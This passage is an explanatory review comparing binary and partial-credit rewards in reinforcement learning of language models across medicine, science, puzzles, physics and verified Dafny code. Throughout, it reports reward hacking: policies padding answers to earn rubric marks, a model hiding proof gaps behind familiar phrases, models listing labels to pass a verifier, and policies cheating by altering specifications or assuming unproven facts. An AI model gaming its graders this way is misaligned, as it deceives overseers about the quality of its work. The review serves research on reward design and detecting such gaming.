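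Grouping the items without changing their wording raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that cancels its marks raised it to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The reward is the sum of the groups' marks, so padding still increases it somewhat. Putting all the items in one group removes this problem, but in about two-thirds of the rollout groups, every rollout then received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

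None of the study's four domains was mathematics, and the effect varied a great deal between them:

| Domain | Change in appropriateness after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding correct but unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | about 0 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | about +2 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | about 0 | +18.9 |

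Science is the closest to mathematics because its items often require a derivation, such as calculating a threshold energy, and a policy can't satisfy them just by mentioning the right term. The same should be true of a good marking scheme for proofs, which gives no marks for naming a theorem. Appropriateness still fell in science because the reward gave credit for additional correct material. However, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 41.1% to 44.7%. Two judges who saw no marking scheme disagreed about which model gave better science answers. When they had a clear preference, one chose the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90%.

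The medical collapse is a poor guide to how much mathematical training would suffer, because a correct proof with unnecessary remarks is still correct, whereas an overlong medical answer can fail the patient. Mathematical training has similar problems, though. MiniMax's model learned to hide gaps in its proofs behind familiar phrases, and one marking-scheme reward encouraged a model to keep correcting itself without finishing. Adding up weighted marks is most dangerous when a solution can earn many marks for routine work and lose only a few for missing the central argument.

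### Binary verifiers can be gamed too

A binary reward doesn't prevent gaming. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often just listed each example's label, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels. Similarly, Solution C finds the right values of n without showing that there are no others.

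Reward can rise while correctness falls if the verifier accepts unsound solutions. Suppose a verifier accepts half of a policy's solutions, of which 10% are unsound. If it later accepts 60%, of which 30% are unsound, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but the share of solutions that are both accepted and sound falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect this, because the record would look the same if every accepted solution were sound. They propose auditing some accepted solutions and using the results to correct the update. In an experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness.

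A graded reward differs from an exact answer check mainly in that it can give credit for almost fooling the grader. Under an exact check, a wrong answer to an AIME problem earns 0 however convincing the working looks, so the policy has to reach the right number before training can reinforce a shortcut. A model that grades the working may give a slightly higher score for each more polished phrase. GRPO can then push the policy toward such phrasing step by step, even in groups where every answer is wrong and a binary reward would produce no update. A language model that only passes or fails a proof falls between the two, since style can influence its verdict but a small improvement in style often doesn't change it.

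If a policy exploits a grader on problems with known answers, developers can see its marks rise while accuracy stalls or falls, as Gao and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues did. But if a policy reaches right answers by unsound reasoning, its binary reward and measured accuracy both rise, so someone has to read the solutions to notice. Proofs have no answer key to compare with the marks, so someone has to read them whether the reward is binary or gives partial credit.

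## How do graded and binary rewards compare in training experiments?

Experiments that change only the reward have had mixed results for partial credit. Compared with binary rewards, graded rewards performed better by more than 20 percentage points in one experiment, worse by up to 9 points in another, and about the same in others.

### An early comparison on word problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their reinforcement learning was simpler than GRPO. The model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, they kept some according to a rule, and the model learned to imitate those. The simplest rule was to keep solutions with the right answer. Another was to pick the best of 96 candidates for each step, using a reward model trained on 1,560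 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. A third used a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

Annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each trained model. In every row below, a reward model also chose which of 96 attempts to submit.

| Starting model | Rule for keeping solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong step despite right answer |
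|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | Right answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted with five examples | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Trained on human solutions | No reinforcement learning | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained on human solutions | Right answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Trained on human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Trained on human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

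Uesato and colleagues concluded that feedback on answers is enough to get right answers, but that sound reasoning needs feedback on the process or a reward model that imitates such feedback. When a majority vote chose the submission, training with feedback on answers gave 23.5% wrong answers and a 19.8% rate of flawed reasoning, while imitating human solutions gave 22.3% and 11.4%.

The best-known contrast, 12.4% flawed reasoning against 3.8%, exaggerates the effect of the reward because the two models also started differently. Among models that had first learned from human solutions, keeping solutions with right final answers led to as little flawed reasoning as grading each step. The choice of reward mattered more for the prompted model, where grading steps instead cut the rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. Even that drop is uncertain, because the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both annotators must agree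 that a step is wrong and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

The reward model behind the 5.5% result was trained on binary labels, with none for individual steps. Its judgments still agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Binary labels had thus produced a graded reward that was sensitive to reasoning, much as PRIME's did later. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

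### Marks for matching calculations

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, returned to GSM8K with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against answers that a program can check.) Their process reward is the share of the policy's steps whose calculations match the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that take over one and a half times as many steps. They trained one policy with GRPO for each of five mixtures:

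| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The process reward led by 10 points, but each figure comes from a single run. Giving steps a 10% weight scored 4.5 points lower than giving them none, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. If the drop was due to chance, then two runs can differ by several points, and the 10-point lead looks less reliable. The process reward also partly rewards the final answer, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives it.

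According to the abstract, step marks also improved the reasoning, but the detailed results contradict this. On 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained policy's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-trained policy and 60% for the policy with a 90% weight on steps. Only 64% of the process-trained policy's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the answer-trained policy, even though the process-trained policy was rewarded for matching steps. A sample of 45 may be too small to trust.

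### Marks for part of a sequence

Researchers can test whether additional levels help by scoring the same thing twice, once all-or-nothing and once with partial credit. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, did nearly this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two puzzles that each have a single best solution. The first is to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. The second is to find a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest selection of rows, kept in order, whose values keep rising. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the solution is rows 3, 4 and 5, and the answer is its length, 3.

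The answer reward gives 1 to any response whose answer is 3, whichever rows it lists. The exact reward gives 1 only for the rows 3, 4, 5. The prefix reward gives the fraction of the correct list that the response matches before its first error, minus 0.1 if the list has the wrong length. A response that lists rows 3, 4 earns 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, while one that lists 2, 4, 5 earns nothing because its first row is wrong.

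For the timetable, Alam and Rastogi took the most common sequence in 256 attempts. It was correct for 34% of problems after training on answers, 72% after training with the exact reward and 71% with the prefix reward. On the subsequence puzzle, the exact and prefix rewards raised accuracy from about 8% to 42% and 40%. Accuracy was much higher when the reward checked the sequence instead of the number, but partial credit for the sequence made almost no difference. The prefix reward did better only on the length of the subsequence, which was correct for 70% of problems, compared with 63% for the exact reward.

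Another experiment rewarded a single step. A standard method for the timetable begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, so the reward was 1 for a correct sort and 0 otherwise. Accuracy fell to nearly zero because the policy gave the sorted list as its answer. Training on answers afterwards restored accuracy if the policy had trained on sorting for only 10 updates. After 30 updates, accuracy didn't recover, even on the training problems. Combining the sorting reward with rewards for the answer and the sequence avoided the collapse but did not improve on the sequence reward.

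### Marks for good form in physics

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, recommends the binary reward after comparing it with a graded one in five parts. The policy has 8 billion parameters, reads diagrams as well as text, and trained on 2,268 physics problems with 16 rollouts each. A rollout under the graded reward earns

- 1 for the right answer,
- 0.10 for putting anything in the answer box,
- 0.15 for units that a program recognises,
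- 0.20 for a fraction that a program can parse,
- −0.25 for an answer that violates conservation of energy or momentum by more than 5%, where the data allow a check.

The program caps the total at 1. After 60 training steps, accuracy was as follows, with the spread across three binary runs in the last column:

| Benchmark | Before training | Binary | Graded | Spread of binary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
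| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% | ±6.4 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% | ±1.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% | ±1.7 |
| PhysUniBench (open-ended) | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% | ±3.6 |

Only one run used the graded reward. It scored 4.9 and 6.4 points below the binary reward on the two olympiad benchmarks, and these gaps are probably real because they are several times the spread between runs. The 8.9-point gap on PhysReason is closer in size to the noise, although the other two binary runs scored about 11 points higher there than the binary run in the table.

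Yang attributes the result to the additional marks reversing the order of 14.3% of pairs of rollouts in the same group. Of these reversals, 87% were between wrong answers. In one example, a group has four right and four wrong rollouts for a problem whose answer is 19.6. One wrong rollout answers 42.0, with units and a well-formed fraction, and earns 0.45. Another answers 19.8, which is much closer, but contains no fraction and earns 0.25. GRPO's formula gives them advantages of about −0.45 and −0.96, whereas the binary reward gives both −1. The graded reward therefore penalizes the worse answer less because it includes units and a fraction.

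The paper's second argument, that a binary reward gives the advantages the greatest possible variance, is weaker because dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group a variance of 1, whatever the reward. The marks for wrong answers narrow the gap in average advantage between right and wrong rollouts, but in this example only from 2 to 1.91.

Physics-R1 is good evidence against rewarding work for looking tidy, but much weaker evidence against partial credit for correct reasoning, because none of the marks depends on whether a step follows from the one before. Yang also removed the problems that the policy always or never solved, and partial credit can help most on the ones it never solves.

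### Marks from a program verifier

Partial credit had its largest advantage on computer programs that come with proofs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification for every possible input. The verifier usually needs annotations, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. In annotation repair, the model receives a working program and writes the annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the annotations.

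When a proof fails, the verifier lists the obligations it couldn't establish, for example that an index stays within an array. The graded reward is the weighted share of obligations met, plus 2 for a complete proof. A complete proof earns at least 2, and a partial proof without cheating earns at most 1. The training program counts the obligations before each attempt, so the policy can't improve its share by setting itself easier ones. The policy loses 1 for altering the specification and 3 for assuming something it should have proved. The binary reward is 1 for a sound, complete proof and 0 otherwise. Both rewards are tested with the same number of training steps and the same settings.

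| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The published percentages fit a test set of roughly 125 programs, so the gap on annotation repair is about two programs. The gap on code generation is far too large to come from a few programs, but the reward given to the policy was not the only difference between those runs. Each policy had a helper, a second model trained on annotation repair that could rewrite the policy's annotations, and the helper had trained on the same kind of reward as the policy. This can account for only a small part of the gap, because the policy trained on graded rewards reached 88.7% without a helper, while the one trained on binary rewards reached 71.0% with one.

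The effect of the penalties is harder to separate from that of the partial credit. Under the binary reward, a policy that cheats and one that honestly proves nine out of ten obligations both score 0. The graded reward gives them different scores, so some of its advantage may come from discouraging cheating.

### Why do the results differ?

The table shows the comparisons, with results as percentage correct. For the two puzzles, "binary" means the exact reward for the sequence.

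| Study | Task | Model size | What earned partial marks | Marker | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Word problems | 70B | Correct steps | Model trained on human labels | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Palandye and colleagues | Word problems | 0.5B | Matching calculations | Program | 53.8 | 63.7 |
| Alam and Rastogi | Timetable | 7B | Correct start of the sequence | Program | 72 | 71 |
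| Alam and Rastogi | Subsequence | 7B | Correct start of the sequence | Program | 42 | 40 |
| Yang | Olympiad physics (PhysOlym-A) | 8B | Format, units, fractions | Program | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| Ma, Zhang and colleagues | Annotation repair | 35B | Proof obligations | Verifier | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Ma, Zhang and colleagues | Code generation | 35B | Proof obligations | Verifier | 71.0 | 93.5 |

The policy's starting success rate doesn't explain where partial credit helps most. The untrained policy solved about two-thirds of the tasks in both annotation repair and code generation, yet the gap between graded and binary rewards was 1.5 points on one and 22.5 on the other. On PhysOlym-A, the binary reward did better even though the policy started at 8%, a low rate at which partial credit might be expected to help most.

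Ma, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails. If the policy succeeded 66.1% of the time on every task, all eight attempts would fail in only about one group in 5,700. Their explanation therefore works only if success rates vary a lot, with many tasks the policy almost never solves. This is possible, since a policy that always solves two tasks out of three and never solves the third also averages two-thirds. The two kinds of task may well differ in how much their success rates vary, despite their similar averages.

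Grader reliability doesn't explain the pattern either. The same verifier graded both code tasks. Lean's grades for single tactics are just as reliable, but they added at most 1.3 points. A program can check without error whether a list is sorted, but rewarding the sort still ruined the policy.

A better predictor may be whether the policy can earn partial credit without getting closer to a full solution. It could sort the timetable perfectly without ever choosing a schedule, and it could earn 0.45 in Physics-R1 with hardly any physics. Meeting every proof obligation or getting the whole sequence right, however, requires solving the problem. But partial credit that tracks progress toward a solution helped a lot only in code generation, so it doesn't guarantee a gain. On the puzzles, the policy evidently succeeded often enough to learn from the exact reward, and half of the training problems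 came with hints. This explanation fits the results, but it is easy to find one that fits seven comparisons after seeing them.

### Do outcomes already contain the information?

In theory, scores for whole solutions can contain nearly as much useful information as scores for steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed collection of n solutions, each with H steps and a single total score. A learner searches for step scores that add up to the totals as closely as possible, then trains a policy on them as if an annotator had supplied them. For any policy π, the resulting error in its estimated average score is, with high probability, at most of the order of

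H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of scoring rules the learner considers, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π takes a particular step to how often the policy that generated the collection takes it. Halving the error requires four times as many solutions, and doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many. This growth is steep, but slower than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

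The proof rules out large errors in the step scores that cancel in every total, such as scoring one step 0.3 too high and the next 0.3 too low. It uses states that many solutions pass through. Different beginnings lead into the same state and different endings lead out of it, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in the total of another.

The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step scores, that the true scoring rule is among those considered, and that the collection covers the steps the new policy will take. The last assumption is difficult to meet for language models. The state is usually the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and Jia and colleagues note that covering steps essentially means covering whole solutions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 correct choices, C is 2²⁰, or about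 a million. Standard guarantees for learning from true step scores also depend on C, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable in the worst case, but the theorem no longer guarantees that either works with a practical amount of data.

GRPO also doesn't do what the theorem describes, because it never computes scores for individual steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithm, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. If a designer has to use GRPO, grading steps might still save a lot of training.

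They also prove that rewarding each step by how much it improves on the average outcome of some fixed policy leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes, while rewarding it by the expected outcome itself can lead to a worse one. This favours scoring steps by progress rather than by the chance of success, at least when the scores are accurate.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to policies that generate their own data during training, as in GRPO. Outcome scores again suffice under a coverage condition, and the number of samples needed grows as H³. But they also construct a two-step problem where outcome scores require a number of samples exponential in d, the number of features in the scoring rule, while step scores require only about d².

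### Can right answers select for sound reasoning?

A binary reward might also be enough to improve the reasoning itself. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make a simple argument for this. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group that contains both right and wrong answers, the average GRPO advantages are

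- (1 − p)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning,
- −p(α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, the update favours sound reasoning, although the verifier never looks at it. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the averages are about +1.00 and −0.43.

A lucky solution in that group still has an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound solution with the right answer. Unsound reasoning does worse on average only because it fails four times out of five, and some shortcuts fail much less often. If recalling a memorised answer works 95% of the time and deriving it works 90% of the time, the update will favour recall. The theorem assumes that all unsound reasoning is equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't cover this case. Alam and Rastogi may have seen a similar effect in the subsequence puzzle. Training on the answer alone made the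 policy stop writing out its reasoning within a few updates, and its answers improved while its sequences remained poor.

Wen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained on binary rewards. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model whose reliability they checked by hand. The trained version did better for every number of attempts up to 1,024. When only the answer counted, the original model caught up given enough attempts. That pattern had led other researchers to suspect that such training adds no new ability.

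Wen and colleagues compared training on a binary reward with no training, so their result is consistent with that of Mang and colleagues, whose graded reward more than doubled the share of problems solved soundly compared with a binary one. A binary reward can improve reasoning, and a better reward can still improve it much further.

### What developers use

Reinforcement learning on math problems with final answers has usually used binary rewards. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a paper on training without a verifier, calls learning from checkable answers the standard way to teach models long reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to check answers wherever possible, because rules resist manipulation. When the correct answer has no fixed form, training uses a reward model to check whether the response matches it.

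DeepSeek's engineers tried process reward models early in R1's development but abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects developed, they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also thought a model-based process reward would inevitably lead to reward hacking and require repeated retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* extends the objection to any neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether it scores steps or outcomes. The engineers did use reward models for general conversation, which rules can't score, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

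The objection about computation has weakened since then, because judges used only a small part of the computation in NVIDIA's proof training. MiniMax's trouble with a single judge suggests that the concern about reward hacking has weakened less.

Developers have moved to graded rewards mainly for problems with no final answer to check, as DeepSeek, NVIDIA and MiniMax did for proofs. Those projects don't show what reward the companies now use for problems with a numerical answer.
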